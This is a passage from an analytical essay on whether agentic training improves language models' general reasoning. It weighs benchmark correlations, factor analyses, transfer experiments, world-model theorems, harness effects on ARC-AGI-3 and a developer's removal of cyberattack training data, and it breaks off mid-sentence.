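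In one experiment, skills that a student model learned from separate teachers also didn't combine automatically. The student learned programming from one teacher and how to work with long documents from another. It improved at both, but its score on questions about long programs barely changed. If the same is true of tool use and reasoning, a student could do well on separate tests of each and still gain little on problems that require both.

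A developer with ten teachers could measure transfer by distilling a second student without the agentic teachers and replacing their share of the training with more written problems. If the second student did as well as the first in mathematics and science without tools, the agentic teachers would have added nothing to the first student's general reasoning.

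## Whether a shared cause explains why both abilities rise together

Training experiments change one model and measure the result. Researchers can also compare many finished models, and in these comparisons the two abilities clearly go together. Epoch AI, which collects benchmark results, ranked models on 17 benchmarks and measured how well each pair of rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median agreement was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics.

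Reasoning and acting ability may rise together because practice at acting improves reasoning (the feedback claim), because better reasoning makes a model a better agent, or because a common cause, such as a larger network or better pre-training data, raises both.

### Why the correlation cannot decide

Let A be a model's agentic skill and R its reasoning skill, both measured in standard deviations, and suppose their correlation across models is 0.8. Each explanation can produce exactly this figure:

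- Feedback: R = 0.8A + other influences
- Reverse: A = 0.8R + other influences
- Common cause: A and R each equal 0.89G + other influences, where G is the common cause (0.89² ≈ 0.8)

The explanations differ in what happens when training changes one skill directly.

| Change | Feedback | Reverse | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training raises A by 1 | R rises by 0.8 | R stays the same | R stays the same |
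| Training raises R by 1 | A stays the same | A rises by 0.8 | A stays the same |

Benchmark tables list only the scores of finished models, so they can't show which of these would happen. All three processes may also operate at once.

### How factor analysis works

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, caused this pattern. Factor analysis estimates how strongly each test is related to such a hidden factor.

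For example, suppose scores in mathematics and science correlate at 0.72, mathematics and agentic tasks at 0.63, and science and agentic tasks at 0.56. If one factor explains all three correlations, each is the product of the two tests' loadings, which are their correlations with the factor. The loadings must then be 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for science and 0.7 for agentic tasks, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring each loading gives the share of variation in that test that the factor explains, which averages about 65% across the three tests.

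A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. With five unrelated tests, this sum would account for only about 20% of the total variation, so a much larger share indicates that the tests have something in common.

Language models show a stronger general factor than people do. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that one factor explained 66% of the variation in benchmark scores, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples. They suspect that the similarity of the benchmarks inflated the figure somewhat. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. These shares aren't directly comparable,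 because they depend on which tests and models the researchers chose.

The number of factors also depends on the method. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues found three factors in an earlier analysis, and Ilić and Gignac needed two factors for an acceptable fit when they tried to divide the tests by type of ability.

Epoch AI uses the general pattern to combine benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

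1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but α is 0.08 for the first and 0.21 for the second. The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It summarises their scores without using any information about how developers trained the models, so it can't explain why the scores rise together.

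### What the general factor might be

Part of the general factor is progress over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so almost any two tests will rank them the same way. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47 to 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. After removing this trend, the first component still explained 77% of the remaining variation, compared with 90% before. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and training budget, so a common cause could explain much of the remaining variation.

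There is some direct evidence that model size matters. One of the three factors in Burnell and colleagues' analysis, which they called comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights. Developers fix that number before training begins, so practice with tools can't have caused a model's size.

The correlation also appeared before developers trained models heavily as agents. Ruan and colleagues, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), used weaker models' scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on two agent benchmarks. The predictions were accurate, even though developers at that time trained models mainly on language and code. Agentic training therefore probably didn't create the correlation, though it may have strengthened it since.

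Mutualism, a psychological theory of human intelligence, closely resembles the feedback claim. It holds that separate abilities help one another develop, as when better reading helps a child learn science. Factor analysis would then find a general factor even though no single general ability existed. We would therefore expect a strong general factor if acting and reasoning improved each other, but also if a larger network improved both.

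The common cause could also lie outside the model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written in late 2025, contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own training, but developers pay for all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. In the contingent world, the shared cause would be the developer's budget, and if a company stopped paying for mathematics training, its models would soon fall behind in mathematics, however good they were as agents.

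### Where agentic skill departs from the general factor

Epoch AI found that the first component explained about half the variation across dozens of benchmarks. A much smaller second component was borderline statistically significant. It had high weights on agentic tests such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on tests of vision and the hardest part of FrontierMath (−0.26). The author named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest scores on it and OpenAI models, including GPT-5, had the five lowest.

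The models that were best as agents for their general level were weak at advanced mathematics, which would be unexpected if agentic practice strongly improved mathematics. The author considers this weak evidence for the contingent world. The second component had to include some negative weights, because the method requires each component to be unrelated to the previous one and the first had only positive weights. The result also describes Claude's mathematics relative to its general level, so it doesn't show that agentic training made Claude worse at mathematics.

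By May 2026, the pattern had partly changed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models were still better at software engineering than their general scores would predict. But in mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores, a smaller gap than earlier models had. Agentic training may have started to help with mathematics, or Anthropic may have trained Claude more on mathematics.

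Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, compared models' scores on ordinary tests with their behaviour as agents. They gave each of 15 models seven scores for skills such as reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. They then rated how well each model planned, chose actions and recovered from mistakes in 1,451 attempts at banking tasks in τ²-Bench. Their predictions for each company's models came from a formula fitted only to other companies' models.

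The ordinary scores predicted only part of the agentic performance. Predicted and actual success on the banking tasks had a rank correlation of 0.42. Claude models scored 5 to 8 points higher as agents than predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost 14 points lower, even though its reasoning score was higher than Claude Sonnet 5's (70.6 against 66.2). When Guo and colleagues restarted three models from identical points in the same conversations, Gemini again broke the bank's rules most often, even when prompted to check its work.

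If reasoning alone determined agentic skill, Gemini should have been the better agent. Its developer probably trained it differently, which would affect agentic skill without changing reasoning much. But 15 models are very few for fitting a formula with seven inputs, and all the tasks came from one kind of business. Guo and colleagues also cite *PACE* (2026), which found that a small set of non-agentic questions could predict overall scores on agentic benchmarks. *PACE*'s non-agentic benchmarks include BFCL, a test of function calls, so some of the questions may have measured skill with tools.

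### Whether learning mathematics helps with other tasks

Training on reasoning alone gives a more direct test of the reverse explanation. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one by reinforcement learning (RL), with a reward for correct answers, and the other by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They then tested both on mathematics, other reasoning tasks, and tasks that need little reasoning.

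| Test | Before (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
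| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

ACPBench consists of multiple-choice questions about plans, and the model doesn't carry any out, so the rise in planning from 10.7% to 65.4% isn't strong evidence that mathematics helps a model act. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the original model probably failed to give answers in the expected form. The copy trained by SFT improved even more, and so did another SFT copy that imitated solutions written without long reasoning. All three trained copies may mainly have learned to give answers in the expected form.

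This one test also dominates the paper's main measure. The Transferability Index compares the average relative gain on a group of tests with the average relative gain in mathematics:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere ÷ average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the change in score divided by the original score. After RL, the gain is (57.7 − 42.6)/42.6 = 35% on GPQA, 37% on LiveCodeBench, 7% on HeadQA and 511% on ACPBench, for an average of 148%. Dividing that by the 176% average for mathematics gives an index of about 84%, although the paper's figure is 79.6%. Without ACPBench, the average outside mathematics falls to 26% and the index to about 15%. Leaving out ACPBench lowers the SFT copy's index from 86% to slightly below zero.

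Low starting scores distort the index in mathematics too, because the model scored 13.0% and 9.3% on the AIME competitions before RL. RL raised mathematics scores by an average of 26.2 percentage points and scores on the other reasoning tests, excluding ACPBench, by 9.5. By that measure, about 36% of the gain transferred. The paper reports an average of 60.0% for other reasoning after RL, but this appears to be a misprint, since the four scores average 51.0%.

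Practising mathematics therefore seems to have helped with science and programming, though by much less than the printed index suggests. The experiment had no control with random rewards, which can greatly improve some Qwen models' performance in mathematics. None of the tests involved acting over many steps, so the results provide little evidence on whether better reasoning makes a better agent.

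### Why imitation causes more forgetting

RL and SFT differed most clearly on tasks that need little reasoning. RL raised the scores on all four of these tests, while SFT lowered them all, including by 27 points on instruction following. Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for models that other developers had released. On such tasks, it was negative for all nine SFT models but for only one of the six RL models. The difference was less consistent on other reasoning tests, where some SFT models did better than some RL ones.

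SFT changed the way the model wrote, even on unrelated tasks. When asked for a resignation email, the SFT model made 158 word choices that the original model had ranked lower, while the RL model made only 14. The SFT model's choices included many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", so it had evidently learned to deliberate even on unrelated tasks.

Some of this apparent forgetting may come from the grading. The 2.3% score on HaluEval is so low that the model may have stopped answering in the format the grader expected. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, was also 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. The two methods may need different rates, but a fair comparison would test several for each.

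The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reports that on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it has written itself, matters most, whether the feedback comes from RL or from supervised learning. Imitating another model requires larger changes in how a model writes. This would help explain why training on tool use by imitation so often weakens other abilities, but it isn't a reason to expect tool use to improve reasoning.

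### Thinking before acting

Within a single task, better reasoning seems to go with better tool use. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models they had trained to solve problems with a code interpreter. Weaker models reasoned briefly and called the tool often, while the strongest reasoned at greater length before each call and made fewer calls, over 70% of which succeeded.

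One 4-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% on AIME 2024 and 68.1% on AIME 2025 with the best training method, compared with 54.7% and 40.9% with the baseline method. But the methods also differed in how far each update could change the model and in whether they penalised very long attempts. Reasoning at length before each tool call may therefore have resulted from better training rather than caused the higher scores. A direct test would be to train two copies of the model by the same method, requiring only one to reason at length before each call.

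*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses statistical analysis of agents' behaviour to identify a "deliberate" trait, which offers a way to measure this habit. Models score high if they analyse each new observation before acting and low if they go straight from one tool call to the next. Comparing these scores with success on the same tasks, among models of similar general ability, would show whether the pattern holds beyond mathematics.

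But good reasoning doesn't automatically produce good tool use. Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had already learned to reason at length. It started with high scores but hardly used the interpreter, and its tool calls fell almost to zero during training. After imitating examples of tool use, it used the interpreter much more, but it ended up no better than a model that hadn't started out reasoning at length. The theorem prover that could barely call functions is a more extreme example of strong reasoning without tool skill.

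Amazon's *Portable Reasoning* reports a similar gap between reasoning in text and reasoning while acting. A model that solved mathematics problems well in plain text did much worse when the same problems appeared on a web page, where it had to click on a box and type the answer. It often described what it was about to click instead of working out the solution. RL on a few thousand such web problems greatly narrowed the gap. The model also improved on web versions of questions in history, law, medicine and other subjects.

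Amazon then added a stage of reasoning practice before training on ordinary web tasks. In the examples it gives, the resulting agent checked pages more carefully than one trained directly on web tasks. We would expect this if better reasoning led to better actions, but Amazon gives no scores. The practice also took place on web pages, so the model may have learned to use the interface as well as to reason. Training another copy on the same problems in plain text would separate these effects.

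### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could start with three copies of one model, so that size and pre-training data can't explain any difference between them. Using the same amount of computation, they would train one copy on agentic tasks, another on written reasoning problems, and the third on ordinary text. Each copy would then take a reasoning test without tools and an agentic test with unfamiliar tools. The researchers would repeat the experiment with a larger starting model.

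| Result, compared with the copy trained on ordinary text | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Agentic training raises the reasoning score | Feedback |
| Reasoning training raises the agentic score | Reverse |
| Neither kind of training raises the other score, but the larger model does better on both | Common cause |

The answer could easily be a mixture, so the size of each effect matters. If agentic training added 20 points to the agentic score and 2 to the reasoning score, 10% of the gain would have transferred. If reasoning training added 10 points to the reasoning score and 6 to the agentic score, 60% would have transferred, so transfer from reasoning to agentic tasks would be much stronger. Measuring gains in percentage points would keep a benchmark with a very low starting score from dominating the result, as ACPBench dominates the Transferability Index. The researchers would also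 need to check for the effects of answer format and random rewards.

If acting and reasoning strengthen each other, the gains should also build up over time. A fourth copy could test this by alternating between agentic tasks and written problems for several rounds, using the same total computation as the copy trained only on written problems. If the feedback claim is right, the fourth copy should eventually score higher on the reasoning test, despite spending only half as much of its training on written problems.

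## Whether interaction teaches what text cannot

Besides the experiments, there is an argument from principle that acting must add something to what a model can learn from text, but it depends on the doubtful assumption that a model reading text is only watching. Watching a system shows which events go together, while changing it shows which events cause others. A model that only watched would miss knowledge that any agent could get by trying things. This would help explain why Silver and Sutton expect a model that never tests its ideas to get stuck.

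### Two explanations for one log

Suppose a website's log shows, for each hour, whether a diagnostic mode was on and whether pages loaded slowly.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic mode on | 40% | 10% |
| Diagnostic mode off | 10% | 40% |

The diagnostic mode may be slowing the site down. In that case, the mode is on half the time, and pages are slow in 80% of the hours when it is on and 20% of the hours when it is off. Or the software may turn the mode on when pages are slow. In that case, pages are slow half the time for some unrelated reason, and the mode is on in 80% of slow hours and 20% of fast ones. Both explanations produce the same table, so nobody could tell which is right by collecting more rows of the same log.

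An engineer could test whether the mode is the cause by switching it on at randomly chosen hours. Pages would be slow in about 80% of those hours if the mode is the cause, and in about 50% if it isn't. A result of 16 slow hours out of 20 would be about 47 times as likely if the mode is the cause as if it isn't, because (0.8/0.5)¹⁶ × (0.2/0.5)⁴ ≈ 47.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, thinks machine learning systems based on statistics are "prevented from reasoning about actions, experiments and explanations", whatever their training objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote him in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

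### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that seems to favour the proponents of learning by acting. It shows that an agent which is good at long tasks must have learned how its environment responds to actions. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability P that a given action leads from one state to another never changes.
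- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions, and doesn't choose between them at random.
- The agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, including goals that offer a choice of routes. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have.

Under these assumptions, someone who sees only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

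√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle 101 steps, and at most about 0.02 for one that can handle 1,001. The agent's choices therefore contain a more accurate world model when it can handle longer tasks.

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a button sometimes opens a door. The agent can pull the left lever and aim for the door to open at most r times in ten presses, or pull the right lever and aim for more than r. Its first action shows which goal it prefers. If the button works 70% of the time, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than six" when r is 6, but "at most seven" when r is 7. A switch at that point implies that the button works between about 65% and 74% of the time, and using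 more presses narrows the range. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

The argument fails for agents that care only about the next state. To open the door now, an agent needs to know which button is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can reveal nothing useful about the exact probabilities. This gives some support to the idea that long tasks teach things short ones don't.

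Real agents rarely see the whole state of the software they operate, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires δ below one half, and the estimate becomes less accurate.

However, the theorem doesn't show where an agent's world model must come from. A capable agent must have one, but could have learned it by reading. Richens and colleagues' test agents learned from logs of between 500 and 10,000 random actions in an environment with 20 states, so they hadn't chosen any of the actions they learned from. With the longest logs, the average error in the recovered probabilities was about 0.03, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's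 third assumption.

The theorem also covers only one environment at a time. An agent could know exactly how a web shop responds to every click without knowing any geometry. It may not even understand all the causes within its own environment. If two features of the state always change together, as the diagnostic mode and the slow pages do, an agent can pursue its usual goals perfectly without knowing which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues point out that it would need this knowledge to adapt when the environment changes. Achieving new goals in a familiar environment therefore takes less causal knowledge than coping with an unfamiliar one, which is what the feedback claim is about.

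### Learning to experiment by reading

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a learner could learn to experiment from records of others' experiments. They built systems of five variables, some of which affected others, and changed the connections in every round. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what happened, then used what it had found to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The learner only imitated records of the expert and never acted during training.

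In all the training records, D had no direct or indirect effect on E. In the test, D was on the strongest path to E, and the learner could run its own experiments. It found and used the new connection, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy much more closely than simple rules such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had produced the largest value. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered, it also learned to leave the irrelevant ones alone, including in combinations it had never seen.

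The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) trained only to predict text. In each puzzle, the model could change an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which property earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. The model could still discover that the third mattered in a new puzzle, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

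These results contradict the strong version of Pearl's claim. A learner that only studies records can still acquire a general method of finding causes, provided the records include interventions. Text contains many of these, such as experiments reported in scientific papers and programmers' accounts of what happened when they changed a setting. Lampinen and colleagues argue that data from an experiment are still interventional when a model reads about the experiment instead of running it. If someone had switched the diagnostic mode on at random hours and described the results in a single forum post, a language model could learn the mode's effect from that post, which it couldn't do from the whole log.

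But the learner still had to experiment in the test, because it had learned from reading how to find out which variable affects E, and the answer for a new system wasn't in anything it had read. This is a good reason to give models tools, even if using them doesn't change the weights. Lampinen and colleagues also used much simpler systems than most real ones, and they expect active training to produce more robust strategies than reading does.

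### Training on simulated experience

Several groups have trained language models on the results of actions and measured what improved. Much of this work uses the term "world model", but not always in the same sense. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers have applied it to predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

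In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) used VirtualHome, a simulated household, as the world model. A search program planned chores in it, and other agents wandered around moving objects at random. The researchers turned records of this activity into text exercises, such as listing the rooms an apple had passed through, and trained language models on them by supervised fine-tuning. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J improved from 30% to 67% at counting objects and from 34 to 99 out of 100 at tracing an object's path.

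Some of the improvement carried over to bAbI, a separate set of simple reasoning questions. GPT-J's score rose from 37% to 59% on questions about the order of events, but fell from 40% to 26% on questions that required combining two facts. General language ability changed little. The model became about 3% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, and Xiang and colleagues report that it matched or beat its earlier scores on part of SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The SuperGLUE result is weak evidence because GPT-J originally scored only 41 to 59% on those tests, most of which offer just two answers, so it had little ability to lose.

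Xiang and colleagues also had to protect the model's general ability, so they penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for ordinary text and trained only a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning GPT-J without these protections lowered its score on questions about which objects a chore requires from 78% to 51%, while fine-tuning with them raised it to 85%.

Meta applied the same idea to software on a much larger scale. Its Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), has 32 billion parameters and learned from records of more than 120 million Python functions as they ran. After each line, the model had to predict the values of the program's variables. For example, one short program sets y to 1 and then adds y × i to it for i = 0, 1 and 2, so the model had to predict that y becomes 1, then 2, then 6. Meta also included 3 million records of other language models working as software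 agents. It kept the failed attempts because they show how an environment responds just as well as successful ones do.

The finished model scored 96.6% on MATH-500 and 76.0% on AIME 2024. These are strong results for its size, but it had also gone through extensive RL on mathematics, so we can't tell from them how much the program records added. Meta found that the model kept its scores on standard tests only if about 30% of the data at this stage came from the earlier, general mixture. So in both Meta's work and Xiang and colleagues', the experience didn't preserve general ability by itself, and the developers had to protect it.

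In both projects, the model learned how its environment works from records produced by other agents or programs. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead had models learn from the results of their own actions. They started from records of an expert at work. At each step, the model also tried several actions of its own, and the researchers saved the results. In one method, the model learned to predict these results before it learned to imitate the expert. In the other, it compared the results and explained in writing why the expert's choice was better. For example, it might write that a red shirt matches the requested colour but costs $30 when the budget is $20.

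Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments. In WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 47.3% of the time after imitation, 58.6% after learning to predict the results of actions and 58.2% after writing explanations. It succeeded only 25.0% of the time when it explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to. This is one of the clearer signs that a model can learn something from the results of its own actions, although the two kinds of explanation also differed in whether they compared alternatives. The benefits extended to unfamiliar tasks within the same environments. On new household tasks in ALFWorld, for example, predicting results raised the score from 63.3% to 78.1%. But these are all agentic tasks, so they don't show whether either method improves general reasoning.

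### Does the content of the experience matter?

If a model acts better because it has learned how its environment works, teaching it false facts about the environment should remove the gain. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, using a method closely related to Zhang and colleagues' first one. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduced the method, which uses RL to reward a model for predicting what it will see after an action. Training raised correct predictions in ALFWorld from 16.8% to 76.2%, by the same measure used for the reward.

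Che and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They rewarded the first for predictions that matched the true result, the second for predictions that matched a real result from an unrelated step, and the third by coin toss. The second copy was therefore learning things that weren't true. A separate language model then judged the predictions.

| Training reward | Correct predictions (%) | ALFWorld, one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 64 attempts (%) |
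|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| Matches the true result | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Matches an unrelated result | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin toss | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

Training on the truth raised success by about 26 points, compared with 23 for training on unrelated results and 19 for training on coin tosses. The copy that learned false facts became much worse at prediction but did almost as well on the tasks as the copy trained on the truth. When the prompt no longer listed the permitted actions, the copy trained on the truth scored 9.0%, while the other two each scored about 14%.

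All three copies had practiced writing out their thoughts about a situation before giving an answer. Afterwards, each weighed alternative actions more often and issued fewer commands that failed. Each also spent no more than about 3% of its steps repeating the same cycle, compared with 25% before training. The model didn't need correct information about the environment to form these useful habits.

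Random rewards caused the same problem for claims about mathematics, in a model from the same family. Zhang and colleagues' findings are less vulnerable to it because they also found gains in Llama models and compared their methods with imitation, not with an untrained model. Still, training their models on mismatched results would show how much of the improvement came from knowledge of the environment.

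General ability may also make a model better at prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment so that other agents can train in them. According to the paper, predicting the next state accurately takes reasoning, knowledge and the ability to follow instructions and handle long contexts. That is a good reason to expect a better reasoner to be a better simulator, but it would take a separate experiment to show that learning to simulate also improves reasoning. The paper also reports that agents trained with deliberately difficult simulated situations outperformed agents trained only in real environments. If so, an agent can learn a great deal from a model's simulation of an environment without interacting with the real one.

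### Language models in control of robots

Text seems most likely to fall short in teaching physical action, yet general-purpose models are quickly getting better at it. Anthropic found that newer models are much better than older ones at adjusting their strategies and at turning images and other sensory information into suitable actions.

This suggests that general ability can extend to physical action. A model that can break a problem into steps and correct its mistakes can apply the same skills to moving a body around a room. But testing a finished model doesn't change its weights, so success with a robot can't show that controlling robots improves reasoning. Even if the developer had included robot data in training, a score on robot tasks wouldn't measure their effect on the model's mathematics.

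The physical skill may also lie outside the language model. Anthropic found that success depended heavily on how researchers connected the model to the robot. Models that had to drive the joints themselves mostly failed. They completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that could already produce the movements, and they couldn't control humanoids without one. In such a system, the controller is a tool like a calculator, and the language model decides how to use it. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on this way of using robots, adds that language models are slow to issue each command. A model that pauses for several seconds can choose which shelf a robot should walk to, but it can't keep the robot from falling over.

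To find out whether robot training improves reasoning, researchers could train one copy of a model on a robot's camera images, commands and results, and another on written descriptions of the same episodes. They would then test both on physical prediction and mathematics, with no robot involved. If LeCun is right that text leaves out too much about the physical world, the first copy should be better at predicting where a pushed cup will land. If it were better at that but not at algebra, robot training would have taught it something that text couldn't, but not how to reason in general.

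## What the frontier models of 2026 show and how forecasts use it

Most of the controlled experiments used models far weaker than today's best, and the gains that proponents expect may appear only at a much larger scale. The strongest models of 2026 have become better at both acting and reasoning. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and record scores for operating a computer and browsing the web. But OpenAI attributes Astra to combined work on pre-training, RL and alignment, so the scores alone can't show which change produced which gain.

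### How much of the ARC-AGI-3 score belongs to the model

Early results on the ARC-AGI-3 games were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Astra's two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses and different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks. ARC Prize tried six of these settings in each harness.

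| Reasoning effort | Notes only (%) | Hidden reasoning kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The effort setting hardly mattered when the harness kept Astra's reasoning, but more effort usually helped a great deal when Astra had only its notes, probably because it had to redo earlier reasoning. On games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used about half as many tokens in the one that kept its reasoning.

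The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for announcing the AGI era based on the higher score. That seems too harsh, because the second harness adds no knowledge of the games. It gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning and shortens long conversations. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also play badly, and if they did better with their memory restored, we would still credit them for it. But ARC Prize has good reason to keep reporting the lower score, because its standard harness treats every developer's model alike and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with visible notes.

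The harness also matters more for some models than for others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on the same two features tripled the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, which develops its own harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. A harness added 37 points to Astra's score and about 70 to Opus 5's, so we can't credit a fixed number of points to the harness and the rest to the model.

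A high score on these games doesn't require a frontier model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. The system was built for the competition, so the result is little evidence of how well it would do elsewhere.

To test the feedback claim, OpenAI would need to train a version of Astra without agentic training and run it in both harnesses. If that version also scored 99% when its reasoning was kept, the agentic training would have contributed almost nothing to the score.

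### Success at paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) is closer to ordinary employment. It tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

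This is a large improvement in useful work, but the underlying change in skill may be smaller than it looks. Suppose a project has 20 parts and the client rejects it if any part is bad. An agent that gets each part right 83% of the time delivers an acceptable project about 2.4% of the time (0.83²⁰). At 95.7% per part, it succeeds about 41% of the time. A model could make most of that improvement by learning to check its work, which Barnett and colleagues expect long tasks to teach.

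Astra's 21% also shows that near-perfect play in unfamiliar games doesn't guarantee success at paid work. Because agents need tools to deliver most freelance projects, the index has no natural version without tools. It measures what the whole system can do, so a sceptic about the feedback claim can accept its results.

### A model that practised less hacking

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, came close to running an experiment on transfer while trying to make Kimi K3.1 Pro safer. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and also tested a version trained without those cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

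| Model | Flaws exploited (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 |
| K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 |

The released model made most of the improvement without direct practice. It gained 47.7 points, or 83% of the 57.2 points gained by the version that kept the material. In log-odds, which allow for the ceiling at 100%, its gain was 73% as large.

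Transfer from other work is a plausible explanation. Attacking software and ordinary debugging both require reading unfamiliar code, guessing what might break it, trying the idea and learning from the error. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes RL on hundreds of kinds of task at once. In one project, the model started with a simulated human that collapsed within seconds and got it to walk continuously for 11.2 seconds. When changing the reward didn't fix the arms, the model probed the simulator directly to find out why.

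But the comparison has several confounds:

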